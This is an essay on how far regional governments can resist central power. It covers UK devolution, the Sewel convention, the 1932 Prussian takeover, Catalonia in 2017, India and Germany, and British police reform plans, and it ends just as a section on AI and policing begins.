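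The Scotland Act 1998 lets the Scottish Parliament make laws on every subject the Act does not reserve to Westminster. McKay (2026), in *how devolution works*, lists defence, foreign affairs, the union with England and the civil service among the reserved subjects. Health, education, housing and most of the justice system are devolved. Wales has a similar arrangement with a longer list of reserved subjects. Northern Ireland's arrangement comes from the Belfast Agreement of 1998, which largely ended thirty years of violence and requires unionists and nationalists to govern together.

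| | Scotland | Wales | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Act | Scotland Act 1998 | Government of Wales Act 2006 | Northern Ireland Act 1998 |
| Legal system | Its own | Shared with England | Its own |
| Promise in law not to abolish the legislature without a referendum | Since 2016 | Since 2017 | None |
| Right in law to leave the UK | None | None | Yes, if a majority votes for a united Ireland |

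The promise to Scotland followed the 2014 referendum, in which 55% voted against independence. The Scotland Act now declares the Scottish Parliament and Government permanent, and provides that only a vote of the Scottish people can end them. On the orthodox view, a later Parliament could repeal that clause and then abolish both without anyone's consent. A few senior judges have suggested that Parliament's power has limits, but no court has acted on the suggestion. In a 2005 case about a ban on fox hunting, Lord Hope wrote that parliamentary sovereignty was no longer absolute, "if it ever was".

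The civil service is a reserved subject, so officials in Edinburgh work for Scottish ministers but belong to the same service as officials in London. Landau and colleagues attribute the strength of American states partly to their separate personnel. Scotland is weaker in this respect, although its teachers, nurses and police officers work for Scottish bodies.

### The Sewel convention and the Miller ruling

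The main protection for devolved powers is the Sewel convention. In July 1998 Lord Sewel, a minister, told the House of Lords that he expected Westminster would not "normally" legislate on devolved matters in Scotland without the Scottish Parliament's consent. He borrowed the idea from London's practice towards Northern Ireland's old parliament. The UK and devolved governments wrote the convention into a memorandum in 2001, and Parliament put it into the Scotland Act in 2016.

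In January 2017, a majority of the UK Supreme Court held in the Miller case that ministers could not begin to take the UK out of the European Union unless Parliament passed an Act. Leaving would also change the powers of the devolved legislatures, but all eleven judges said that whether Parliament needed those legislatures' consent for the Act was not a question for a court.

The judges reasoned that conventions are political, so the penalty for breaking one is political as well. If Parliament had wanted to turn the convention into a legal rule, it would not have written that "it is recognised" that Westminster will not "normally" legislate on devolved matters without consent. The judges also cited the Bill of Rights of 1689, which bars courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament, and a 1960s appeal from Southern Rhodesia. Parliament had legislated for that colony despite a convention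 requiring its government's consent, and the judges in that appeal called the convention very important but without legal effect.

The Miller ruling restrained the prime minister, but it did so by giving the decision to the Westminster Parliament, where a prime minister usually has a majority.

The constitutional lawyer Chris McCorkindale points out that Scotland has weaker protection than the centre. Statute limits a devolved legislature, so the UK government can go to court when Scotland oversteps, whereas the limits on Westminster are political and Scotland has to negotiate.

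For twenty years, negotiation usually settled disputes over consent. Allen and Paun report in *Labour should commit to both the letter and the spirit* that the three devolved legislatures consented to more than 200 Acts between 1999 and 2019 and refused only nine times, and that amendments at Westminster settled most of those disagreements. Brexit ended this pattern. The Institute for Government counted 28 votes by the legislatures to refuse consent during the 2019–24 parliament, on 19 bills, and 99 to grant it. Parliament passed the Act that approved the withdrawal agreement even though all three legislatures had refused consent.

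Relations improved after Labour won the 2024 election. By May 2026, according to McKay, the Scottish Parliament had not refused consent to anything the new government proposed. The Welsh parliament, the Senedd, refused once, on a policing bill in March 2026, against its own government's advice (Senedd Research, *Legislative Consent in the Sixth Senedd*, 2026). Labour had also promised a new memorandum to strengthen the convention. The UK Government reported that a committee of ministers from the four governments was due to discuss it in February 2026 but ran out of time.

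The improvement is good news for Scotland and Wales, but it suggests that the convention works when ministers in London want it to. The convention also has gaps that a hostile minister could use:

- It covers Acts of Parliament but not the regulations that ministers make under them. Since 2016, Acts have increasingly let UK ministers make regulations in devolved areas, sometimes without the consent of Scottish ministers.
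- The UK government decides whether a bill touches devolved matters at all. Allen and Paun found that devolved governments had no way to dispute its view on the Illegal Migration Act, for example.

### The Internal Market Act

While the UK belonged to the European Union, European rules limited how far England, Scotland and Wales could set different standards for goods. Under the Internal Market Act 2020, which replaced those rules, a product that is legal to sell in one part of the UK can generally be sold in the others, even if it breaks their rules. Scotland can still ban a kind of packaging made in Scotland, but Scottish shops may then sell the same packaging from England. Because England is by far the largest market, its standards will often prevail.

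The UK government accepted that every section of the bill related to devolved matters. The Scottish Parliament and the Senedd refused consent, but the bill became law on 17 December 2020, 99 days after ministers introduced it. There is no sign that the refusals delayed it. The House of Lords achieved more than the devolved legislatures, winning a concession that lets ministers exempt differences in standards that the governments have agreed among themselves.

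The Welsh Government then sued. Judges ruled that the challenge was premature without a particular Welsh law to test it against, and the case ended in August 2022 when the Supreme Court declined to hear it. The Act stayed in force throughout.

In 2023, Scottish ministers needed an exemption from the UK Internal Market Act 2020 for a scheme that would make shoppers pay a small deposit on cans and bottles. Only UK ministers can grant such an exemption. They offered one on condition that the scheme left out glass, and the Scottish Government postponed the whole scheme. UK ministers had a reasonable case that drinks companies needed one set of rules across the country. But recycling is a devolved matter, and before the Act, the devolution settlement did not require Scotland to get their permission.

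Two years earlier, Westminster had shown that it could also change the law during a court case. In March 2018 the Scottish Parliament passed a bill to keep EU rules in devolved areas after Brexit. The UK government's lawyers referred the bill to the Supreme Court, and the referral automatically stopped it from becoming law. Before the judges ruled, Westminster passed its own withdrawal Act and barred the Scottish Parliament from modifying it. In December the judges found that most of the Scottish bill had been lawful when it was passed, but that the withdrawal Act had since made much of it unlawful.

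UK law officers have referred two more Scottish bills since then. The one on children's rights became law almost three years after MSPs (members of the Scottish Parliament) first passed it, and the one on local government took about five years. In these disputes the central government delayed regional legislation, the reverse of what Landau and colleagues expect from federalism.

### A referendum and a blocked bill

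The Scottish Parliament held the 2014 independence referendum with the UK government's agreement. The two governments used section 30 of the Scotland Act, which lets them temporarily move a subject from the reserved list to the devolved one. When later prime ministers refused to do this again, Scotland's first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, proposed to hold a referendum in October 2023 anyway. In June 2022, her government asked the Supreme Court whether it could do so.

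In *Reference by the Lord Advocate of devolution issues*, decided on 23 November 2022, five UK Supreme Court judges agreed that a Scottish bill for an independence referendum would relate to two reserved matters, the union with England and the UK Parliament, even if the result had no direct legal force. The ruling left Westminster in control of every lawful route to Scottish independence. The prime minister did not have to act to block the referendum, so the case could not delay him.

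A month later, MSPs voted by 86 to 39 to make it easier for people to change their legal sex. The bill dropped the requirement for a medical diagnosis and lowered the minimum age from 18 to 16. On 17 January 2023 the Scottish secretary, a UK minister, blocked it under section 35 of the Scotland Act. Section 35 applies even to bills on devolved subjects, but the minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that a bill would conflict with international obligations, defence or national security, or that it would change the law on reserved matters and make that law work less well. The Scottish secretary argued that the bill would disrupt equality law, which applies across Great Britain.

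The Scottish Government challenged the order in the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court. In December 2023 the judge, Lady Haldane, ruled that the minister had acted lawfully. Scottish ministers decided not to appeal, and the bill has never become law.

Section 35 is a milder power than the Indian president's power to refuse a state's bill on the cabinet's advice. A UK minister has four weeks to use section 35, must publish reasons, and may have to defend them in court. India's president faces none of these requirements. UK ministers have made only one section 35 order since 1999.

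| Dispute | What the devolved government did | How long it delayed the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Market Act, 2020 | Scotland and Wales refused consent; Wales sued | No visible delay |
| Independence referendum, 2022 | Scotland asked the Supreme Court for a ruling | No delay, since the centre only had to refuse |
| Gender recognition bill, 2023 | Scotland sued | No delay; the order applied throughout the case |

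Scotland's courts have done more to restrain a prime minister than its government has. In September 2019 Boris Johnson suspended the UK Parliament for five weeks as the Brexit deadline approached. Judges in London held that the decision was not a matter for the courts. On 11 September appeal judges in Edinburgh ruled it unlawful, in a case brought by more than 70 members of the UK Parliament, and two weeks later the Supreme Court agreed with them. The Scottish and Welsh governments both joined the Supreme Court case to oppose the suspension. Scotland kept its own legal system after the union of 1707, long before devolution, but the case supports Kaufman and colleagues' view that separate courts are among the regional powers that matter. It also resembles the case in Uttarakhand, where the state's High Court was the first to rule against the centre.

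### Northern Ireland under direct rule

Northern Ireland had its own parliament, at Stormont outside Belfast, from 1921. The same unionist party won every election, and the Catholic minority faced discrimination in housing, jobs and local voting. After rioting in 1969, the British government sent in the army. On 30 January 1972, "Bloody Sunday", soldiers shot dead 13 people at a civil rights march in Derry.

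Edward Heath, the prime minister, decided that London had to control security. Northern Ireland's government refused to give up that responsibility and resigned. Heath announced direct rule on 24 March, and the Act suspending the Stormont parliament, which had existed for half a century, became law on 30 March. A further Act abolished the parliament in 1973.

Few people would call this a power grab. Heath was dealing with a region near civil war whose government had failed to treat its citizens equally, the kind of case Bulmer has in mind when he defends powers of intervention. Heath said he meant the suspension to be temporary, but London governed Northern Ireland directly until December 1999, apart from five months in 1974. The suspension also did not bring peace, and 1972 became the deadliest year of the conflict.

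Britain had helped to set up a government in Northern Ireland in which unionists and nationalists shared power, but it lasted only five months. In May 1974 unionist workers who opposed it went on strike and shut down much of the electricity supply. Parliament's legal supremacy did not give London the workers to replace them, and the army advised that soldiers could not run the power stations. The government collapsed within two weeks of the start of the strike.

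After 1999, the UK government resumed direct rule of Northern Ireland when the parties there could not govern together, mainly because of disputes over disarming the Irish Republican Army. It suspended the new institutions four times, twice for only a day, and the last suspension ran from October 2002 to May 2007. The UK Parliament then repealed the standing power that ministers had used to suspend them. When Northern Ireland had no working government in 2017–20 and again in 2022–24, civil servants kept the departments running and the UK Parliament passed budgets and some laws. Ministers could have asked for direct rule but preferred not to, partly because the Irish government and nationalist parties objected.

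### The abolition of the Greater London Council

The abolition of the Greater London Council (GLC) looks more like a government removing an opponent. The GLC ran services such as planning, waste disposal and, until 1984, public transport, for nearly seven million people. From 1981 Labour controlled it under Ken Livingstone, who cut bus and Underground fares and displayed London's unemployment figures on the roof of County Hall, across the river from Parliament.

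Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives promised in their 1983 manifesto to abolish the GLC and six similar councils in other English cities. They argued that these councils were wasteful and duplicated the work of the boroughs and districts below them. Labour ran all seven by then, and opponents saw this as the real reason for abolishing them. Both explanations may be right. Many experts doubted that abolition would save money, but governments of both parties had reorganised English local government before, and the Conservatives had put the plan to voters.

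The GLC ran an advertising campaign against its abolition, and polls found that most Londoners wanted to keep it. The House of Lords rejected a plan to hand the council to borough nominees for its last year, so ministers left the elected councillors in place without holding the election due in 1985. The GLC closed on 31 March 1986, almost three years after the manifesto. The government spent most of that time preparing the legislation and getting it through Parliament. At the next general election the Conservatives gained two seats in London.

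London went without a citywide government until 2000, when a Labour government restored one after a referendum. The abolition fits Bermeo's description of executive aggrandizement in form, because the government used a lawful vote to remove an institution that opposed it. The abolition did not lead to autocracy, and Thatcher's own party removed her in 1990.

### What protects Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

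The GLC could not make laws, and no referendum had approved it. Voters did approve the present devolved legislatures. In 1997, 74% of those who voted in Scotland backed a parliament, and in 1998, 71% in Northern Ireland backed the Belfast Agreement. In Wales only 50.3% voted yes, according to the Institute for Government's *Welsh elections 2026*, but a much clearer majority voted in 2011 to give the assembly full lawmaking powers in devolved areas. A prime minister who abolished any of these bodies without another referendum would struggle to present the decision as the people's will, as Erdoğan presented his changes in Turkey.

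Most people in Scotland and Wales also regard their country as a nation, whereas Londoners do not see London as one. An attempt to abolish or weaken the Scottish Parliament would probably lead some Scots who now prefer the union to support independence. That risk is the closest thing Scotland has to a veto, but it deters only a prime minister who wants to preserve the union. The 2022 ruling also weakens the deterrent, because Scots could not lawfully vote to leave without Westminster's consent.

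Northern Ireland has firmer protection. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in Miller that the people of Northern Ireland have a legal right to choose between the UK and a united Ireland. The Northern Ireland secretary must call a vote if a majority for leaving seems likely. The Belfast Agreement is also part of a treaty with the Irish government, so a prime minister who permanently abolished the Agreement's institutions would break international law and put the peace at risk. Parliament could still abolish them under domestic law.

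These political defences are strongest against abolition, which everyone would notice. They are weaker against measures like the Internal Market Act, because few people protest over matters such as the rules for selling bottles. A government could take back a good deal of power through technical laws and ministerial regulations while leaving all three legislatures open. India's central government has weakened states in a similar way since 2014, without dismissing their governments.

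### The elections of May 2026

The Scottish National Party (SNP), which wants independence, won 58 of the 129 seats in the Scottish Parliament on 7 May 2026. The SNP and the Greens, who also want independence, won 73 seats between them, according to SPICe's *The results are in* (2026). Labour and Reform UK, a right-wing populist party that had never won seats at a Scottish election, took 17 each. John Swinney of the SNP stayed on as first minister without a majority.

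Wales changed more. Labour, which had led every Welsh government since 1999, fell to nine of the 96 seats. Plaid Cymru, which wants Welsh independence, won 43 and formed a minority government under Rhun ap Iorwerth. Reform came second with 34. Sinn Féin, which wants a united Ireland, already held the post of first minister in Northern Ireland, where a unionist deputy first minister has equal power.

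Politicians who want to leave the UK now head all three devolved governments. The United Kingdom therefore meets Kaufman and colleagues' second condition, that regional leaders be independent of the national leader, about as fully as a country can. Scotland meets the first condition, strong regional powers, much better than Wales does.

The three parties have also begun to work together. Their leaders met in Wales in September, and the Scottish political magazine *Holyrood* published their memorandum of understanding (*In full*, 2026). De Figueiredo and Weingast would expect a united front to be harder for the central government to defeat, but these parties are united by wanting to leave the state and may be less interested in restraining its government. Michel's finding that regional office strengthens a national opposition applies to them only partly, because the SNP contests 57 of the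 650 seats in the House of Commons and Plaid Cymru 32, so neither can replace a prime minister at an election.

Their pressure may already have had some effect. Downing Street had called a second independence referendum "off limits", but in August the Scottish Government published a new independence bill anyway. On 9 September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said a referendum was possible if a majority supported one, though he did not give up the power to refuse (Holyrood, *Indyref possible if majority support one, Andy Burnham says*, 2026).

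### England has no parliament of its own

About 85% of the UK's population lives in England, where many cities and regions elect mayors. The English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, gives these mayors more powers. In *The English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act 2026*, Poole and De Nictolis (2026) describe the Act's spirit as autonomy and partnership, and ask how far its terms can deliver them.

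The Act introduces the name "strategic authorities" for the Greater London Authority and the combined authorities, which are partnerships of neighbouring councils. Their powers include taking over decisions on important building projects, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW. They cannot pass laws as the Scottish Parliament can, and the Sewel convention does not cover them.

Parliament can even change how voters choose a mayor. In 2022 a Conservative government scrapped the system that let people mark a second choice, and the 2026 Act brings it back. The Scottish Parliament, by contrast, can change its own voting system only if two-thirds of MSPs agree, though Westminster could override that requirement too.

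An English mayor can still make a dispute public. In October 2020 Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, refused for about ten days to accept tighter Covid-19 restrictions unless the government paid more to people who would lose income. Ministers imposed the restrictions without his agreement. The row made him one of the best-known Labour politicians outside Parliament, and by August 2026 he was prime minister. Holding regional office had helped him rise nationally, much as it helped João Doria become a presidential contender in Brazil.

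England fills 543 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, and 326 make a majority. A prime minister could govern without the support of any MP from Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, and the anger of voters there might not hurt the government at the next election. England's mayors could object, sue or campaign, but they have no laws of their own and no legislature whose consent the government would be expected to seek.

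## Who commands the police when centre and region disagree?

Laws and court rulings protect a regional government only if both sides obey them. If a national leader sends officers to remove a region's ministers, those ministers must decide whether to order their own police to resist, and the police must decide whether to obey, even if the law settles who may give the order. The hardest test came in Germany in 1932, when the national government removed the government of Prussia, which commanded the country's largest police force.

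### The takeover of Prussia

About three-fifths of Germans lived in Prussia. A coalition led by the Social Democrats had governed it for most of the time since 1920, but lost its majority in April 1932. The Nazis won 162 of the 423 seats in the Prussian parliament and the Communists won 57. The two parties would not govern together, and talks between the Nazis and the Catholic Centre Party failed. The Social Democratic premier, Otto Braun, stayed on as a caretaker.

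Franz von Papen became Germany's chancellor in June. He wanted an authoritarian state, and Braun's government was an obstacle to it. Papen removed it within two months:

- In June his government lifted a ban on the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary force, and street violence increased.
- On 14 July President Paul von Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that let Papen take over Prussia. Hindenburg left the date blank so that Papen could choose the moment.
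- On 17 July an SA march through Altona, a Prussian town beside Hamburg, led to fighting in which 18 people died.
- On 20 July Papen told three Prussian ministers that he was now commissioner for Prussia and that their government was out of office. A second decree put the army in charge of Berlin and the surrounding province, including the police there.

On 14 July 1932, President Hindenburg signed a decree allowing Chancellor Papen to take control of Prussia's government, including its police. Papen said that Prussia could no longer keep order. Deadly clashes during a Nazi march in Altona seemed to support him, but they happened three days after Hindenburg signed the decree.

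Carl Severing, the Prussian interior minister, replied that he would yield only to force. That afternoon Papen's newly appointed police chief and two officers led him out of his office. According to *COUP D'ETAT*, a newspaper report of 21 July, Severing gave in when Papen's deputy, Franz Bracht, threatened to arrest him. Soldiers detained the heads of the Berlin police and released them the next day, after they promised in writing to perform no more official acts.

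Severing had commanded about 90,000 police officers, and the army had 100,000 soldiers. The army's advantage was greater than this difference in numbers because the police were spread across Prussia and had no artillery, and the army could probably have counted on help from the SA, which had several hundred thousand members.

### Why Prussia's ministers did not order resistance

The Social Democratic leadership had decided on 16 July not to use force, because it feared a civil war. A general strike looked like a weak alternative. One had helped to defeat a right-wing coup in 1920, but in 1932 more than five million Germans were out of work, so employers could have replaced strikers. Braun's government had no majority in its own parliament. Police officers who fought the army would have been defying an order from the lawful head of state, a president whom the Social Democrats had helped to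 re-elect that spring. A national election was only eleven days away.

The ministers went to court instead. Bavaria and Baden, which had more conservative governments, joined the case because a chancellor who could remove Prussia's government could also remove theirs. On 25 July the judges refused to suspend the takeover while they considered the case.

In October 1932 the court ruled that Prussia had not failed in its duties to the nation, so the president could not use his power to coerce a disobedient Land. But it let him use a separate power, to restore public order, to have the commissioner run Prussia temporarily. Braun's ministers kept only the right to represent Prussia in national bodies and in its dealings with other Länder. By then Papen's appointees had replaced the top administrators and police chiefs. Braun's cabinet still met every week but had almost nothing to decide. In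 1960, by contrast, a temporary court order stopped Adenauer's television company before it could start broadcasting.

Most officials had adapted within days. *A Bloody Conclusion to the Election Campaign* (1932), a collection of news from early August, reports that the head of East Prussia province sent police trainees to Königsberg on Bracht's instructions.

### From Prussia to the other Länder

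Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Because the national government already controlled Prussia, he could put Hermann Göring in charge of its interior ministry. In February Göring promised to protect officers who used their guns against "enemies of the state", and made about 50,000 members of the SA and other nationalist groups auxiliary police. They helped arrest thousands of Communists and other opponents around the election of 5 March.

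The remaining Länder lost their self-government in little more than a year:

| Date | What the national government did |
|---|---|
| 28 February 1933 | Gained the power, by emergency decree, to take over any Land that did not restore order |
| 5–9 March 1933 | Sent commissioners to take over the police in Länder that the Nazis did not yet run, including Hamburg, Hesse, Saxony and Bavaria |
| 31 March 1933 | Reallocated the seats in Land parliaments to match the national election result |
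| 7 April 1933 | Introduced governors who could appoint and dismiss Land governments |
| 30 January 1934 | Abolished the Land parliaments and put the Land governments under national control |
| 14 February 1934 | Abolished the Reichsrat, the chamber in which the Länder had voted |

Bavaria's premier, Heinrich Held, asked the army for protection on 9 March 1933, but the defence ministry in Berlin told its soldiers to stay out. Bavaria had defended Prussia, the largest Land, in court, but Prussia was under Göring's command by the time Bavaria needed help.

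### Could Prussia have resisted?

Historians still disagree about whether the Prussian government should have resisted when the Reich took control of its police in July 1932. Karl Dietrich Bracher, writing in the 1950s, thought that the surrender demoralised the republic's supporters and that even a failed stand would have been better than none. Heinrich August Winkler thinks that resistance would have started a civil war that the democrats would have lost.

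Otto Klepper, Prussia's finance minister, was in the room when Papen announced the takeover. He recalled a year later that Papen and the national interior minister had seemed very unsure. Klepper proposed an hour's break to discuss what to do, but Severing stayed in his seat. In Klepper's account, Papen's side gave the army its orders only after it was clear that nobody would resist. Klepper was writing in exile and had reason to show that he had wanted to fight. But if he was right, an open threat of resistance might have made Papen hesitate.

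Winkler's view is more convincing about a battle, which the police were unlikely to win against the army, than about delay. The Nazi vote fell from 37% in July to 33% in November, so delay did not entirely favour Hitler. If democrats had still commanded Prussia's police in January 1933, Hitler would have needed to take control of the force before he could use it, though Hindenburg might have signed the decree for him, as he had for Papen.

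### Catalonia in 2017

Spain's national government took command of Catalonia's regional police force, the Mossos d'Esquadra, in 2017, when the force had about 17,000 officers. The Catalan president, Carles Puigdemont, planned to hold an independence referendum on 1 October, although Spain's Constitutional Court had suspended it. A judge ordered the police to prevent the vote without disturbing public peace.

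The Mossos mostly sent pairs of officers to polling stations, too few to clear the crowds. The national government had brought in thousands of its own police, who forced their way into some polling stations. Hundreds of people were hurt, and most of the voting went ahead. The Mossos did not openly disobey the judge, but they gave more weight than the national police did to the order not to disturb the peace.

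On 27 October 2017 the Catalan parliament declared independence. The same day, the Spanish Senate let the prime minister, Mariano Rajoy, use Article 155 of the constitution, which allows the central government to take "necessary measures" against a region that violates its constitutional duties. The article resembles Germany's Article 37, but regional governments do not sit in Spain's Senate as they do in Germany's Bundesrat, and Rajoy's party had a majority there. Rajoy dismissed the Catalan government, dissolved the parliament and called a regional election for December. The interior ministry removed the head of the Catalan police (the Mossos), Josep Lluís Trapero, and his deputy took over. The force obeyed its new commanders.

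Trapero's officers had avoided confronting voters, but they were evidently not willing to fight for a new state. He later told a court that he had prepared a plan to arrest Puigdemont and his ministers if a judge ordered it, and in 2020 the court acquitted him of helping the independence movement.

Rajoy's intervention was not a step towards autocracy. Catalonia voted within two months, parties that wanted independence won again, and central control ended in June 2018 when they formed a government. But the police obeyed an order that the Senate had approved, and a less scrupulous prime minister with the same majority could get approval for the same kind of order.

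### Police numbers and command today

The figures below for England and Wales come from the Home Office's *Police workforce, England and Wales* (2026), and those for Scotland come from the Scottish Government's *Police officer quarterly strength statistics* (2026). Both sets count part-time officers as fractions of a full-time officer.

| | Regional or local forces | Main national forces | Who directs the regional or local forces | How the centre could take command |
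|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | About 2.1 million officers (2020) | About a million in the central armed police | State governments, through officers of a national service | President's Rule |
| Germany | About 280,000 staff | About 55,000 staff in the Federal Police | Land interior ministers | Article 91, until the Bundesrat demands an end |
| England and Wales | 145,886 officers in 43 forces | 5,540 National Crime Agency officers | Chief constables | No general power at present |
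| Scotland | 16,430 officers | No separate national force for general policing | The chief constable | An Act of the UK Parliament |
| Northern Ireland | Just over 6,000 officers | No separate national force for general policing | The chief constable | An Act of the UK Parliament |

Regional and local officers outnumber national ones everywhere in the table, but a national government in conflict with one region can concentrate its forces there. Germany's Federal Police could easily outnumber the police in Bremen, which has about 3,000 officers, but would have more difficulty in North Rhine-Westphalia, which has more than 40,000.

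### India's national officers in state forces

India's constitution gives policing to the states, but officers of the Indian Police Service hold most of the senior posts. The centre recruits these officers, about 4,500 in all, and assigns each to a state for most of their career. The state government decides where they work and can suspend them, but only the centre can dismiss them. An ambitious officer therefore has reason to keep both governments happy, and a chief minister cannot count on the police leadership in a dispute with the prime minister.

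West Bengal tested this arrangement twice under Mamata Banerjee. In February 2019 investigators from the centre's CBI went to the home of Kolkata's police commissioner to question him about a fraud case. City police stopped them and took several to a police station. Banerjee began a sit-in, and the centre sent paramilitary police to guard the CBI's offices. Two days later the Supreme Court told the commissioner to answer the investigators' questions in a neutral city and barred the CBI from arresting him, and both sides complied.

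In December 2020 a crowd attacked the convoy of the BJP's national president in West Bengal. The centre then ordered three police officers responsible for the area to leave the state for national posts. The state's chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, refused to release them and they stayed, even though the centre's view prevails in such a disagreement under the rules.

The centre can also send its own armed police. It normally does so at a state's request, but in 1968 it sent them to Kerala during a strike without asking the state's communist-led government. A 1976 constitutional amendment gave the centre express authority over such deployments. These forces may support the states' 2.1 million police officers but do not replace them in everyday work. The centre would have to impose President's Rule to command those officers directly, and the governor would then give the orders.

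State governments can lose control of their police too. In May 1973, members of Uttar Pradesh's armed constabulary mutinied over their pay and conditions. About thirty people died when the army put down the mutiny. The chief minister resigned, and the centre imposed President's Rule.

### Germany's Article 91

Each German Land commands its own police, though the Federal Police can help if the Land asks. Article 91 of the Basic Law covers emergencies that threaten the existence or free democratic order of the federation or a Land. If the Land concerned is unwilling or unable to fight the danger, the federal government may take command of its police and bring in police from other Länder, though no federal government has ever done so.

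The Bundesrat must approve federal coercion under Article 37 in advance. The federal government can take over a Land's police under Article 91 without that approval, although the Bundesrat can end the takeover at any time. Abstentions count as no votes, so they make it harder to approve coercion and also harder to end a police takeover. A chancellor who wanted to control a Land's police would therefore find Article 91 easier to use, provided the Constitutional Court accepted that the emergency was real.

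In Germany, soldiers may help the police only if the police are not enough, and may fight only organised insurgents who carry military weapons. They must stop if either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat demands it. In 1932, Papen and Hindenburg could use the army without asking anyone.

Under the same rules, if the AfD came to power in Saxony-Anhalt, an AfD interior minister would direct the Land's police from the first day. The federal government could take command only if it could point to a danger that the Land refused to fight, not merely because it distrusted the minister.

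### Plans for a national police service in England and Wales

Ministers in London cannot tell a British chief constable whom to arrest. In England and Wales, elected police and crime commissioners, or in some areas mayors, set the budget and can dismiss the chief constable, but the chief constable directs operations. Police Scotland answers to a public authority. Scottish ministers appoint the authority's members and can give it instructions, though not about particular operations.

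Central government has still been able to bypass local opponents. During the miners' strike of 1984–85, chief constables used a national centre in London to move thousands of officers into the coalfields, although several Labour-run police authorities objected. In 1987 the Court of Appeal ruled that the Home Secretary, the minister for policing, could supply forces with plastic bullets and tear gas even if their local police authority refused to buy them.

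A UK Government policy paper of January 2026 proposed much greater central control. A new National Police Service would set binding standards for training, data and technology, and buy equipment for every force. It would eventually absorb the National Crime Agency and counter-terrorism policing. The Home Secretary could direct it to assist other forces. During riots, a national coordinator for public order could require forces to send officers elsewhere and to follow the coordinator's strategic plan. Chief constables would still run the response in their own areas.

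There are good reasons for a change. During the riots of summer 2024, forces shared intelligence too slowly and relied on informal requests for help. The government complains that national projects need agreement from 86 chief constables and commissioners, any of whom can in effect veto them. These vetoes waste money in normal times, but they would also slow down a minister who wanted to use the police against opponents.

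*Policing White Paper* (2026), by the law reform charity JUSTICE, welcomes some of the plan but warns about political control. It quotes Peter Fahy, a former chief constable of Greater Manchester, who fears that a future government could appoint a political ally to lead the new service and direct it against illegal immigrants or a racial group. Fahy compares this with Minnesota, where local leaders opposed a large federal immigration operation in early 2026.

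The government says the service's head would be operationally independent and no politician would direct an investigation. It plans to set this out in a revised Policing Protocol. JUSTICE objects that police need only "have regard to" the protocol and that the Home Secretary can rewrite it alone. The plan would also let the Home Secretary dismiss chief constables for poor performance, so a chief who legally refused to send officers to a deployment could still lose the job.

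The plan is far from complete. The UK Government's legislative programme for the year, *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), included a Police Reform Bill. The Institute for Government expected the bill to create the national service, merge local forces and abolish the commissioners, whose terms end in May 2028. But in mid-November there was still no prospect of legislation on mergers, according to Shaw's *Cooke's Recipe for Police Reform* (2026). A review for the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, is believed to recommend fewer than a dozen forces. Twenty-nine commissioners and two deputy mayors, eleven of them Labour politicians, asked Andy Burnham to stop the mergers. Shaw reports that Burnham, who wants to give more power to mayors, is thought to be lukewarm about them.

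Two days after Shaw's article, Mahmood shifted the emphasis to local policing. In the Home Office's *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime* (2026), she announced about 200 local commands, roughly matching council areas, with specialist services above them and the national service at the top. Local commanders would answer to their communities for work such as burglary. The specialist services would handle public order and firearms, so the new commands would give local politicians little influence over the units that matter most in a political crisis.

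Wales has its own government but no control over its four police forces. Mansfield (2026) notes in *Future of Wales’s four police forces unclear under Home Office overhaul* that Mahmood did not say how many commands Wales would have or what would happen to its forces' boundaries. The reform could still give Wales more influence. Mansfield (2026) points out in *Could UK policing reforms provide a roadmap to devolved policing in Wales?* that Wales will need its own system for overseeing the police once the commissioners have gone. The plans leave Scotland and Northern Ireland in charge of their own police.

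### Do rival forces make coups fail?

Some rulers keep armed forces such as presidential guards or militarised police outside the army's command to protect themselves against a coup. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) tested whether it works, using sixteen case studies and data on security forces in many countries over time. A later book by De Bruin used data from 110 countries.

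De Bruin considered two ways a rival force might defeat a coup. It might make the plotters' task harder by requiring them to coordinate with more units, or it might give some soldiers a reason to resist. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had rival forces, and the evidence favoured resistance as the main explanation.

In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), a summary of the book, De Bruin explains that soldiers may also resent competition from rival forces and attempt a coup because of it. If they do, the attempt is more likely to grow into a civil war. In a book review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the reviewer is unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups and would have liked to see whether the results change when researchers measure rival forces differently.

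De Bruin's research applies only indirectly to regional police because it covers forces that protect a ruler from the army. In Prussia, the ruler used the army against a region, and in Venezuela, Chávez's National Guard was too strong for the governors' police. A national leader who takes over a region usually also has a decree or a parliamentary vote, so police who resist risk prosecution. But De Bruin's main finding, that a rival force is useful if some of its members resist, fits the Prussian case. Severing's 90,000 officers never received an order to resist.

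Armed regional forces can be dangerous even when nobody is attempting a coup. In July 2021 police from the Indian states of Assam and Mizoram fought over a disputed border, and at least five officers from Assam were killed. The BJP ran Assam and one of its allies ran Mizoram. The two states agreed to let central police patrol the area between them.

### When officers obey

Under German law, police officers who think an order is unlawful must raise their doubts with a superior. If the superior's own superior confirms the order, they must carry it out, though they may refuse if it would clearly be a crime or would violate human dignity. This rule protects an officer who refuses to shoot at peaceful protesters, but it gives much less protection to one who refuses to accept a new commander, because a change of command is neither a crime nor a violation of human dignity.

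Officers also consider what their colleagues will do. Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup want to be on the winning side, and this probably applies to police too. When Severing left his office and Trapero handed over to his deputy, officers could see that few others would resist with them. The Brazilian governors' public promise of 2021 had the opposite effect, because any officer thinking of helping Bolsonaro stay in power knew in advance that most state governments were committed to opposing it.

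Regional police can probably resist a national leader more effectively by withholding help than by fighting. A leader may be able to seize a ministry with a few dozen officers, but needs far more to search homes, break up protests across a region and guard every polling station. The Spanish government brought in thousands of police for a one-day vote in Catalonia because it could not rely on the Mossos, the regional police, to stop the vote.

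## Could AI replace regional police, officials and records?

With good enough AI, a national government might need fewer police officers than Spain sent to Catalonia. Software can already search records, match faces and draft paperwork, though it cannot go to someone's home and take them away. It also needs data, and regional governments hold many of the records of who people are and where they live.

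### The German ruling on automated police analysis

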